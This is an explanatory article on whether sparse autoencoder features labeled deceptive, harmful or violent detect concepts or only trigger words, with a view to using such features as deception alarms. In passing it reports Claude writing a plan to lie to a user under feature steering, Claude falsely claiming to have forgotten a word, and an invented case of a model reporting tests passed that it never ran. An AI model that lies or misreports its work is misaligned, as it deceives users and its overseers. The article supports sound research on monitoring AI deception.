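# Lexical triggers behind sparse features labeled harmful, unethical or deceptive

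## What a moral label on a sparse feature claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to split that activity into parts, called features, that a person can name. An SAE has thousands or millions of features, too many to examine by hand, so another language model usually writes a short label for each, such as "coffee" or "deception". Labels like "deception" matter to AI safety researchers because a feature that actually tracked deception could serve as an alarm. But a feature with that label may track only the word "lie", and readers can't tell which it tracks from the label alone. The reasons lie in what SAE training rewards and how features get their labels.

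### From tokens to features

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For every token it keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which passes through a series of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model). Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total is called the residual stream. In the first layers, the vector at "lies" holds little besides the identity of the word. Later layers add information from the tokens before it, so the vector differs between a patient who lies on a bed and a witness who lies in court. The vector usually still contains the word's identity, so an SAE has to account for that along with everything else.

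The individual numbers in a vector seldom mean anything by themselves. Interpretability researchers assume instead that a model stores concepts as directions in the space of such vectors, and that it fits in more directions than the vector has numbers by letting them overlap slightly. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, write it as two equations:

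$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector at one token. The first equation turns it into a much longer list $h$, with one entry per feature. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero (some versions also cut off small positive ones), so most entries of $h$ are zero. A positive entry is the activation of that feature at that token. The second equation uses $h$ to compute $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i h_i d_i$ is the sum of these directions, weighted by their activations, plus the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary.

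Training pulls in two directions. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used at the AI company Anthropic, the quantity to minimize is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes feature activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from few features. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token.

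This formula has no term for meaning. The error counts equally at every token, and a feature that encodes which word stands at a position reduces the error each time the word occurs. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how strongly this biases a dictionary toward surface details. They took a standard SAE with 65,536 features, trained on layer 21 of the open model Qwen3.5-9B, and drew 1,000 features at random. A feature passed if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it, all from different documents, shared a meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain. Only 17.2% passed. The other 82.8% are not all word detectors, since a feature with no discernible pattern also fails the test. The result also may not carry over to features chosen for a safety project, which are not random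 draws. Still, the low pass rate is a reason for caution about labels that name abstract concepts.

### How a feature gets its label

To label features, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and the SAE, and collect the passages that activate each feature most strongly. They give these passages to a language model, the explainer, which labels the feature with a phrase for what the passages have in common. Another language model, the scorer, then uses the label to predict where the feature is active in new passages. If the predictions match the real activations, the label gets a high score.

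van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, describe the common ways to keep score. In "simulation" the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. In "detection" it sorts whole passages into active and inactive, where the active ones come from the top of the feature's range and the inactive ones are random text. (The same authors found that such scores depend more on choices like the text sample than on the type of SAE.)

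Language models thus stand at both ends of the process, and there are no correct answers to check either against. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort the resulting errors by source in *DECODE*, a tool that puts human reviewers back into this loop. One of their categories, "Missed Syntax", covers labels that leave out a surface pattern the passages share, such as a piece of a word. They count this as a fault of the explainer, not of the SAE. The feature is regular but has the wrong label. They compare labels from three explainers to catch such errors, but they concede that explainers may agree because they share a bias.

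An explainer seems especially likely to mistake a feature that responds to a word for one that responds to a concept when the word is a moral one. The word "table" appears in passages about kitchens, spreadsheets and parliamentary debates, so an explainer that looks at twenty of them finds little in common except the word. Passages containing "lied" are nearly all about somebody deceiving somebody, so they share a subject as well as a word, and "deception" is the more natural summary.

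The scoring step will not catch the mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "lied". Out of a million passages, 1,000 contain the word, and 950 of those are about deception. Another 10,000 passages describe deception in other words. The explainer is given a handful of the 1,000 and produces the label "deception". The label fits 95% of the passages on which the feature is active and about 1% of the rest, so its score is nearly perfect. Yet the feature is active on only 950 of the 10,950 passages about deception, fewer than one in eleven. The 10,000 passages that would reveal the error make up only 1% of the collection. A random sample of 30 passages will include none of them about three times in four, and including one would barely lower the score.

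Overly broad descriptions can also score well for concepts far simpler than deception. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines how SAEs represent the letters of tokens. On a test sample with equally many tokens from each group, the loose description "contains the letter" scored 0.78, against 0.56 for the letter itself, because a balanced sample does not penalize descriptions that are too broad.

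### Four things that "deception" could mean

A feature labeled "deception" could track at least four things: a word, a topic, a concept however people phrase it, or something the model itself is doing. The table gives invented examples of each.

| What the feature tracks | Active on | Inactive on |
|---|---|---|
| The word "lie" | "Lie down for ten minutes after the injection." | "He told the buyer that the car had never been in a crash, and burned the repair bill." |
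| The topic of deception | "The examiner checked the polygraph and called in the next applicant." | "Lie down for ten minutes after the injection." |
| The concept of deceiving, however worded | "He told the buyer that the car had never been in a crash, and burned the repair bill." | "The examiner checked the polygraph and called in the next applicant." |
| The model's own act of deceiving | "All forty tests passed", from a model that ran none of them | An honest summary of a spy novel |

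These are ideal types, and a real feature may mix them, but they call for different evidence. Telling the word from the rest requires texts that contain it in an innocent sense and texts that describe deception without it. Telling the topic from the concept is harder, because lies in ordinary text tend to appear alongside courts, affairs and spies, so one has to find or write a lie about something as dull as a repair bill. For a feature that tracks the act, reading the sentence is not enough. "All forty tests passed" looks the same whether or not it is true, and whether it is a lie depends on how it relates to the information the model has.

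The same four readings apply to other moral labels. "Violence" could refer to the word "kill", which programmers also use for computer processes, to war reporting, to harm to someone in any wording, or to the model's own part in planning harm. "Moral judgment" could refer to the word "morally", to essays on ethics, to the wrongness of what a text describes, or to a judgment the model is making. Detecting a misbehaving model requires a feature that fits the fourth reading, but the labeling recipe can give the same label to a feature that fits only the first.

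### The safety features of "Scaling Monosemanticity"

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They reported features for landmarks and programming errors, and others they considered potentially relevant to safety, with labels about insecure code, bias, flattery, bioweapons, secrecy, manipulation and betrayal.

They found most of these by writing prompts about a subject and looking at which features were active. On the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate". They note that the top features for a prompt often concern syntax, punctuation or specific words. To filter these out, they used several prompts on the same subject and added "negative"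 prompts on which the feature should stay inactive. How well this works depends on the negative prompts. If every positive prompt contains "lie" and no negative one does, a feature for the word passes the filter.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" gave two kinds of evidence for its safety features: texts chosen from the 20 that activated each feature most, and steering experiments, in which a feature is held at an artificial value while the model writes. When a feature for "secrecy or discreetness" was held at five times its highest observed activation, Claude wrote a plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user. This is evidence that the direction has something to do with secrecy in the model's output. An alarm based on the feature would also depend on when the feature is active in normal use, which the experiment does not show.

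Another experiment came closer to the fourth reading. Researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed that it had. A feature was active just before this false answer, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude admitted that it still remembered the word. The feature was labeled "internal conflicts and dilemmas", so a search of the labels for "deception" or "lying" would have missed it.

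Templeton and colleagues checked more thoroughly whether labels fit the texts for four other features, which they chose because their meaning was plain: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, graded about 1,000 activations per feature on a scale from 0, for a label unrelated to the context, to 3, for one that they describe as cleanly identifying the activating text. Strong activations got high grades. The grades measure only half of what a label asserts, that the concept is present when the feature is active. The other half is sensitivity, the share of new texts about the concept on which the feature is active. The researchers wrote that they had more difficulty measuring sensitivity and left it to later work, apart from checking that the bridge feature was active on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article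 in several languages.

An appendix lists many more safety features, and Claude wrote most of the labels. Some labels are explicitly lexical, such as "The word 'vulnerability' in the context of security vulnerabilities". The ten under the heading "Deception and social manipulation" include "People misleading others, or institutions misleading the public" and "People pretending to do things or lying about what they have done". All ten describe what is in a text rather than what the model is doing. This is as expected, since the example texts came from public collections of web pages, books and similar material, and included none of the dialogues between a user and an assistant on which Anthropic had tuned Claude. Some features are also listed under headings that their labels don't support. "Text expressing an opinion, argument or stance on a topic" is under "Deception and social manipulation",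 and a feature for mentions of drug harm and credit card theft is under "Power-seeking behavior".

None of this contradicts the authors, who warned that there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". They also wrote that many features seemed plausibly useful for safety, but that their work did not show any to be useful. They said the more interesting question was when such features activate.

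### What the 2026 stress test reproduced

Outsiders could not examine Claude's features directly because Anthropic keeps the model private. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They used Llama Scope, a public family of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The labels came from OpenAI's o4-mini through Neuronpedia, a website with a page for every feature of many open SAEs.

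The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose across four groups of sentences that ranged from quantum physics to cappuccino. Steering also worked. After "My favorite drink is", the unaltered model wrote about margaritas and mojitos, but with the feature amplified it wrote about coffee. Some more abstract features, such as one for regret, mourning and sadness, also matched their labels.

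The labels were less reliable. Several features responded to a word or a string of letters. For example, one for "Morocco" was also active on "morals". Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently on the same text and under steering. Within layer 18, Ronge and colleagues took five features with different coffee labels and chose ten terms to match each label. If the labels captured real differences, each feature should have been most active on its own ten terms, but there was no such pattern. One feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens.

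Ronge and colleagues' results count against the labels in "Scaling Monosemanticity", but less than their paper's title suggests. They say that they picked their examples, so their results show that labels fail in certain ways but not how often. Their dictionaries were also far smaller than Anthropic's, they used a different model, and their main experiments did not include a deception feature. However, they did not have to search long for their examples, and nobody can tell from a label alone whether it is accurate. The second problem is more serious when a safety decision depends on the label.

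### Where labels already do work

Many studies use labels to choose features, and their later results depend on that choice. Goyal and colleagues wanted language models to produce less toxic text. To find the features responsible, they fed the model a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and noted the five features with the highest activation and the ten that were active on the most tokens. They then read the features' labels on Neuronpedia and discarded the features that looked irrelevant, which left three to eight per layer for each method.

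A list of swear words is close to a pure test of the first reading. It finds features that are active on swear words, but doesn't show whether they are also active on a cruel remark in polite language. Checking the labels doesn't settle this, because "offensive language" is a natural label for either kind of feature. The distinction may not matter much for reducing toxicity, since a model that stops swearing is less toxic by most measures. Subtracting a single feature in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, brought measured toxicity close to zero at the two highest strengths, but almost all of the output at those strengths was incoherent. The newer Gemma-2-2B stayed fluent, but its toxicity fell less. These results support the claim that the features affect toxic output, but leave open whether they represent toxicity as a concept.

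Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, gave labels a more formal role. Their method trains a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting it along a few directions taken from an SAE. It ranks features by how much their average activation differs between safe and unsafe responses. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, is then given the Neuronpedia label of each selected feature and asked whether the feature is related to AI safety. The instructions list deception, moral judgment and several other categories. Because Qwen receives only the label, without example texts or activations, this step cannot detect errors the explainer made.

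Wang and colleagues present a layer 1 feature labeled "Moral judgments and ethical considerations" as safety-relevant. By layer 1, the model has had little chance to combine words into anything like a judgment, and the paper's plots for Gemma-2-2B show hardly any separation between safe and unsafe responses in layers 0 to 6. The feature seems more likely to respond to words such as "moral" and "ethical", though nobody has published the test that would settle this.

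The method performs well. On Gemma-2-9B it reached a safety rate of 99.6%, compared with 92.4% for the standard technique it modifies, and amplifying 50 of the chosen features in Gemma-2-2B lowered toxicity on harmful prompts from 0.42 to 0.28. But these results concern the features as a group. The authors vary the layers, the dictionary size and the number of directions, but in these comparisons they never drop the label filter or shuffle the labels to see whether anything changes. They acknowledge that automatic labels can have "high recall but poor precision". Such a label can fit nearly all the texts on which a feature is active, but also many on which it is not. The label of the invented "lied" feature above has this problem, with its 10,000 missed passages.

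## Reading a feature's public record for signs of a trigger word

The quickest way to check a doubtful label is to read the evidence that Neuronpedia publishes beside it. This takes a few minutes and no programming, and for some features it is enough to determine whether the label is right. Most of the examples below come from GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is useful as an illustration because its lowest layer is simple enough that certain labels can be proven wrong, but it is far too old and small to show how a current model represents deception.

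In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) released one dictionary of 24,576 features for each layer. Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Five entries on a feature's page give evidence about whether it has a trigger word.

| Entry | What it gives | Possible sign of a trigger word |
|---|---|---|
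| Layer and hook point | Where in the model the SAE reads | A very early layer, above all one before any attention |
| Explanations | The labels and the explainers that wrote them | One label names a word and another names a concept |
| Positive logits | The promoted tokens, which the feature makes more likely to come next | Spellings of one word, or endings that complete unrelated words |
| Activation density | The share of tokens on which the feature is active | A share about as low as the frequency of one word |
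| Dataset | The text that the examples come from | Text in which the word nearly always has its moral sense |

The page can also show the passages that activate the feature most strongly. If the same word has the highest activation in all of them, it is natural to suspect a trigger word. But Bloom warns that such examples "can be very misleading", and a reader who sees twenty passages about liars can make the same mistake as the explainer.

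The promoted tokens are a partly independent check. Most of the labels below come from a method that Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page credits to OpenAI. It gives the explainer a list of tokens, each with the feature's activation on it, and leaves out the promoted tokens. (A newer method on Neuronpedia does show the explainer the top ten promoted tokens, so they are a weaker check on its labels.)

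To find the promoted tokens, Neuronpedia compares the feature's direction $d_i$ with the vector $u_v$ that the model uses to score token $v$ as the next token:

$$\ell_i(v) = u_v \cdot d_i$$

The tokens with the highest values are the promoted ones. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) found that most features in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small had a roughly bell-shaped distribution of these values with a few outliers, often a recognizable group of related words. The tokens with the most negative values rarely made sense. This suggests a rough test. If a list of promoted tokens is meaningful, the feature's highest value should be much larger in magnitude than its most negative one.

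### "Lying" in layer 0

Feature 4132 in layer 0 has two labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "instances of the word 'lying'", and GPT-4o mini, a later model, as "instances and discussions of dishonesty or deception". The top promoted token is "lying", with a value of 3.78, while the lowest negative value is −0.73. "Lie" and "lies" follow, with "liar" and "lied" a little lower. But the top ten also include "laying", "sitting" and "kneeling", which fit the other sense of "lying", the posture.

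This list is more informative than most because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to predict them. The vector $u_v$ in the formula is therefore also token $v$'s input embedding, and the list ranks tokens by how much of the feature's direction their embeddings contain. The embedding of "sitting" contains some of it, but the feature may not be active on "sitting", because the SAE uses separate weights and a threshold to determine when a feature is active.

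The feature's density is 0.014%, meaning it fires on about one token in 7,000. Bloom reports that most features in a healthy dictionary are about this rare, and either a single word or a narrow concept would fit that rate, so density alone can't show which one the feature responds to.

The layer does. "Layer 0" in Neuronpedia's configuration for this dictionary means the residual stream before the model's first block. At that point GPT-2 has only looked up two vectors and added them, one for the token $w_t$ and one for its position $t$:

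$$x_t = e(w_t) + p(t)$$

The activation of feature $i$ is then

$$h_i(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; a_i \cdot (e(w_t) + p(t)) + b_i\bigr)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the feature's encoder weights and bias. No other word of the text appears in the formula. Attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to another, comes later.

The token "lying" is at the same position in "On the couch he was lying" and "To the judge he was lying", so every layer 0 feature has exactly the same activation on it in both sentences. No layer 0 feature can therefore distinguish the two meanings, and the label "discussions of dishonesty or deception" is wrong however well it scores. A layer 0 feature could still respond to many words about deception, such as "liar", "fraud" and "perjury", and that might be useful for finding relevant texts, but it would only be detecting words from a list.

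Anyone who has the SAE's weights can also compute the formula for all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. This gives a complete list of what activates the feature without any example texts.

Whether this argument applies to another feature depends on the hook point listed in its record. Some releases read the residual stream after the block with the same number, so their "layer 0" has already been through attention. In GPT-2, the vector at a word also depends only on that word and the text before it. The vector at "lying" is therefore identical in every layer for "he was lying on the couch" and "he was lying to the judge", because the words that differ come after it. A test of context has to put the differing words before the suspected trigger word.

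### "Lie" and the lieutenant

Feature 1365 in layer 1 has the labels "references to lies and deception" and "instances of the word 'lie' and its variations in different contexts" on Neuronpedia. One block has run before this layer, so the proof no longer applies. The top two promoted tokens, "lies" (1.22) and "utenant" (0.92), still point to the word "lie".

"Utenant" is what remains of "lieutenant" after the letters "lie". Raising its probability helps the model when it has just read the word piece "lie" in a story about soldiers, but not in a story about deceit. The feature is also active on only 0.003% of tokens, about one in 33,000, and references to deception are probably much more common than that on the web.

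The remaining possibility is that the feature combines the word piece with some information about its sense. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, provide evidence on how early in a model that could happen. They collected 1,112 pairs of contexts that share a word. The word has the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half, such as outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the most active feature at the word was the same in both contexts. In GPT-2 Small, different senses got different features more often starting around layer 6.

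That boundary is not sharp. Their SAEs read layer 4 by default, and the examples they show for "space" already have different top features, one promoting "flight" and "gravity" and the other "Layout" and "vacated". They also looked only at the most active feature, which may not be the one that represents the word's sense. Still, a layer 1 feature that recognizes deception would be surprising, and "utenant" makes it even less likely.

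### Two features for "kill", and what disagreement is worth

Neuronpedia lists at least two layer 0 features for the word "kill". Feature 4182 most strongly promotes lower-case "kill", followed by "kills" and "killing". Feature 23641 promotes capitalized "Kill" at 3.82 and lower-case "kill" at 1.52. Each has one label about violence and one about the word.

| Layer 0 feature | Label by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Label by GPT-4o mini |
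|---|---|---|
| 4132 | instances of the word "lying" | instances and discussions of dishonesty or deception |
| 4182 | references to violence or harm, particularly related to killing | instances of the word "kill." |
| 23641 | references to acts of killing or violence | the word "Kill" in various contexts |

GPT-4o mini identified the trigger word for both "kill" features but not for "lying", while GPT-3.5 Turbo identified it only for "lying". Using only the newer or only the older explainer would therefore have missed at least one trigger word.

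Capitalization is a further clue. A killing is no more or less violent when the word for it is capitalized at the start of a sentence or in a film title, so two features that divide mainly by capitalization are hard to read as features for violence. This division isn't visible from either page alone, so it helps to compare a few of the nearest neighbors by direction that each page lists. Kim and colleagues found a similar case in the larger model Gemma-2-9B. One feature was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another only on "state". Each label matched its own examples, and the arbitrary division became visible only when a reviewer read the two side by side.

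A label that names a word has to be closer to the truth in layer 0, but in higher layers it too can be wrong. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every "stop" got a high score although it was much too broad.

Scores also cannot settle such disputes because they can change with the text sampled. van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features on several random samples from one text collection. For three of their four scoring methods, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. If the sample alone can reorder features this much, a small difference between two labels' scores is very weak evidence that the higher-scoring label is better.

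The order in which a person reads the page also matters. Kim and colleagues had three researchers review labels, and one of them read a summary of the labels before the activating passages. For one feature the summary was "missing". The reviewer looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels, but accepted them after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The same reviewer reversed two other judgments in this way, while the two who started from the passages did not have this problem. Three people are a small sample, but it is easy to take the precaution of looking at the passages and promoted tokens first and writing down a guess before reading the labels. One of the three also remarked that surface patterns, which include trigger words, were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

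### Harm, harmony and medicine

Labels about harm are also ambiguous, because harm can mean something one person does to another or something a doctor treats. Several features in GPT-2 Small show how letters, topic and concept get mixed up.

Feature 10308 in layer 1 has only one label on Neuronpedia, "words related to causing harm or negative consequences". It promotes "harm" at 1.31 and "onies" at 1.25, followed by "lessly". The endings complete "harmonies" and "harmlessly", neither of which involves harm. "Endanger" is also on the list, so the direction is also related to the meaning of "harm". Because there is only one label, readers can't look for disagreement between labels as a sign of a trigger word.

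Agreement between labels doesn't guarantee much either. On Neuronpedia, feature 15001, in the same layer, has one label about physical harm and another about death and mortality. The first tokens in its promoted list are "mort", "uary" and "ally", as in "mortuary" and "mortally". The labels name related topics, but neither mentions the letters "mort".

Feature 17401 in layer 0 on Neuronpedia promotes the token "harm" without a leading space. GPT-2 uses this token inside a longer word or after a hyphen, as in "self-harm", and a different one when the word follows a space. The feature also promotes "phys" and "pharmac". One explainer produced the label "references to harm and physics-related terms", and the other produced "terms related to harm and its effects". The first label is more accurate, even though the mention of physics looks like a mistake, because the second omits the tokens unrelated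 to harm. A search for safety features would nevertheless be more likely to keep the second.

In higher layers, the word pieces disappear and the question becomes what sort of harm the feature tracks. Neuronpedia labels feature 2913 in layer 3 "words related to physical injuries or conditions that result from physical harm" and "references to injuries and related medical conditions". The feature promotes "inflicted", "incurred" and "suffered", which often follow "injury". Since "incurred" fits a sports injury and "inflicted" fits an assault, the feature may simply respond to the noun, and nothing on the list suggests that it distinguishes between the two kinds of injury.

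Two features for Llama 3.1 8B, from the Llama Scope dictionaries, also have labels that combine injury with medical conditions, but their Neuronpedia pages neither support nor refute those labels. The promoted tokens of feature 95495 in layer 9 are fragments such as "avras" and "olean". The highest value is 0.07 and the lowest −0.08, so no token stands out. The feature's density rounds to 0.000%, so it is active on fewer than one token in 200,000. The promoted tokens of feature 75524 in layer 17 include "critical", "grave" and "vital", which would suit a hospital report, but also "Trend", "Update" and "Bauer", again at 0.07 or less. Someone who needs either feature has to test it on new text.

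The record of a GPT-2 Small feature in layer 9 has no signs of a trigger word. Neuronpedia gives the feature two labels about harm and injury, and its promoted tokens include "discomfort", "suffering", "injure", "illness" and "distress". The list has no leftover word endings and no series of variant spellings of one word. The feature is active on 0.272% of tokens, about twenty times as many as the "lying" feature. All this fits a broad concept of harm. It also fits a feature that is active on phrases like "we apologize for any" or "may cause", which would promote much the same words, including "inconvenience", the third token on the list. A list with the same idea in many languages, like that of a Gemma 3 deception feature discussed later, would be stronger evidence against a single trigger word.

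### Where promoted tokens mislead

The layer 9 example shows the method's main weakness. Promoted tokens are evidence of what a feature adds to the model's output, but the label usually describes what activates the feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often the activating tokens and promoted tokens coincide in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They drew 100 random features from every layer. For each feature, they took up to 100 sentences that activated it strongly and selected the token with the highest activation in each. They then computed the share of these tokens that were also among the feature's top 20 promoted tokens.

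This share tended to be high in the first half of the layers and fell to nearly zero in the last third. A feature in layer 8 with "primary" at the top of its list was active on "primary", and its share was 0.82. A feature in layer 22 promoted "hair" in five spellings, but none of its most activating tokens was on its list, so a reader of that page would have wrongly inferred that "hair" was a trigger word. Similarly, a late feature that promotes "lie" could be active on "told a blatant", just before "lie" appears.

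So the check works best in early layers, where features should respond to words anyway. Researchers who want to detect deception will mostly look in the middle and late layers, where a feature's page can give reason to suspect a trigger word but can seldom confirm it. It can help to describe both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions based on both are more faithful than descriptions based on either alone. *Query Lens* uses the encoder weights as well as the feature's direction to identify the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes. Researchers still need to test the feature on new text.

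### How common word detectors are

These pages are hand-picked examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often features are mislabeled. Counts of word detectors vary widely with the definition. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) searched GPT-2 Small dictionaries of the same size for features whose activation comes mostly from one word and its variants, and 1.48% of features met its three deliberately strict criteria. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) used a much looser standard, requiring only that some single token be enough to activate the feature, and 76% of features in Bloom's layer 8 dictionary met it. The two figures are compatible because a feature can respond to the bare word "lying" and also to many other things.

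Neither figure is about wrong labels, but Kim and colleagues come closer with their "Missed Syntax" category, for labels that omit a surface pattern. Their three reviewers judged a small number of features by hand, and a classifier extended each reviewer's judgments to all 16,384. This put 0.4%, 5% or 7% of features in the category, depending on the reviewer. The classifier was often wrong, so even this range is unreliable. None of these counts covers moral labels separately, and the rate for them could well be higher.

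A word detector is a valid feature. A model has to register the word "kill" before it can work out which sense is meant, so a good dictionary of layer 0 should have a feature for it. The remedy is to relabel the feature "the word 'kill'" and stop using it as evidence of violence.

If the public record doesn't show whether a feature responds to a trigger word, visitors to Neuronpedia can enter their own text and see where the feature is active. One of Kim and colleagues' reviewers had wanted this function in their tool. For a deception feature, "Lie down for ten minutes after the injection" is a reasonable first entry because it contains "lie" but no deception. With Bloom's dictionaries, the text should stay under 128 tokens, the length of the training passages, because their reconstructions get much worse on longer texts.

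## Inserting trigger words where the concept is absent

"Lie down for ten minutes after the injection" is a sensible first text to try on a "deception" feature, but a single sentence settles little. The feature might be active on it by accident, or inactive because it responds to "lied" and not to "lie". A proper test needs many texts, and it has to vary two things separately: whether a text contains the suspected trigger word and whether it describes deception. That makes four groups. Suppose someone collects 100 texts for each group and counts how many activate the feature. (The numbers in this table are invented.)

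| | Describes deception | Does not describe deception |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "lie" or "lied" | 92 | 81 |
| Contains neither word | 14 | 1 |

Comparing only texts that have both the word and the concept with texts that have neither cannot show which of the two activates the feature. In that comparison, the feature is active on 92 of 100 texts about deception and inactive on 99 of 100 others, so it classifies 95.5% of the texts correctly.

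The other two groups change the picture. The word effect is the average difference the word makes while the concept stays fixed, and the concept effect is the average difference the concept makes while the word stays fixed. In percentage points:

$$\text{word effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(92-14)+(81-1)\bigr] = 79$$

$$\text{concept effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(92-81)+(14-1)\bigr] = 12$$

With 100 texts per group, the standard error of each effect is about 3 points, so the feature does carry a little information about deception, but it mostly detects a word. A hypothetical second feature might be active on 92 texts with both the word and the concept, 6 with only the word, 88 with only the concept and 1 with neither. Its accuracy on the two easy groups is also 95.5%, but its word effect is 4.5 points and its concept effect is 86.5. Only the word-only and concept-only texts distinguish the two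 features.

The concept-only texts measure the feature's sensitivity, and someone usually has to write them. Word-only texts are easier to produce, because one can insert the word into ordinary passages. One or two pairs of original and edited passages are not enough, because small word changes can reorder the active features. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that swapping one word for a synonym displaced roughly 30% of a text's most active features, although it never switched the individual features they tracked on or off.

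### Inserting tokens into ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used insertion on a large scale. They studied features for reasoning, not morality, so applying their results to moral labels is an inference, but the selection problem is the same. Researchers have looked for "reasoning features" by contrastive selection, picking features that are more active on one set of texts than on another. Written-out reasoning, which many recent models produce before they answer, is full of words like "wait", "but" and "let's". Comparing it with ordinary web text therefore sets texts that have both the words and the concept against texts that mostly have neither.

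They began by repeating that selection. Their reasoning texts came from two collections, one with 1,000 hard mathematics problems and one with 6,000 general questions, both with the reasoning written out. The ordinary texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They cut each text to 64 tokens and took a feature's highest activation anywhere in it as the feature's value for that text. To compare the two sets they used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

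$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,\mathrm{R}} - \bar a_i^{\,\mathrm{NR}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\bar a_i^{\,\mathrm{R}}$ and $\bar a_i^{\,\mathrm{NR}}$ are the average values of feature $i$ on reasoning and non-reasoning texts. For each combination of model, layer and collection, they kept the 100 features with the highest $d$. The average $d$ of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments, conventionally a medium to large difference, so on this measure alone they could be taken for "reasoning features".

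Next, to find each feature's trigger words, they ranked the tokens in the reasoning texts by the feature's average activation on each token. They also ranked pairs and triples of neighboring tokens. Then they inserted three of the feature's top ten tokens, two of its top pairs or one of its top triples into ordinary texts. Three tokens are less than 5% of a 64-token text. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as putting them at the start, scattering them, replacing random words with them, and adding them along with the words that usually come before them.

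Finally, they computed $d$ again between 500 ordinary texts with insertions and 500 without, and classified each feature by the insertion method that had the largest effect on it. They called a feature "token-driven" if $d$ was at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "weakly token-driven" from 0.2 to 0.5. They called it "context-dependent" if $d$ was lower or the difference was not statistically significant. The table gives five of their results, each for 100 features.

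| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | Mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | General questions | 26 | 17 | 24 | 33 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

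Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of the features responded to inserted tokens across their 22 configurations. Their appendix includes shares slightly outside this range. The share was 43% in two configurations with Gemma 2 models, and 95% and 96% when they ranked features by measures other than Cohen's $d$.

These percentages include very weak effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a random text with inserted tokens had a higher activation than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a $d$ of 0.8, it would be 71% of the time. Counting only large effects, the share was 23% to 66% in the main experiments and at most 8% in the Gemma 2 models. It is therefore fair to say that many of these features respond strongly to a few tokens in Gemma 3 and the DeepSeek model, but not in Gemma 2. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

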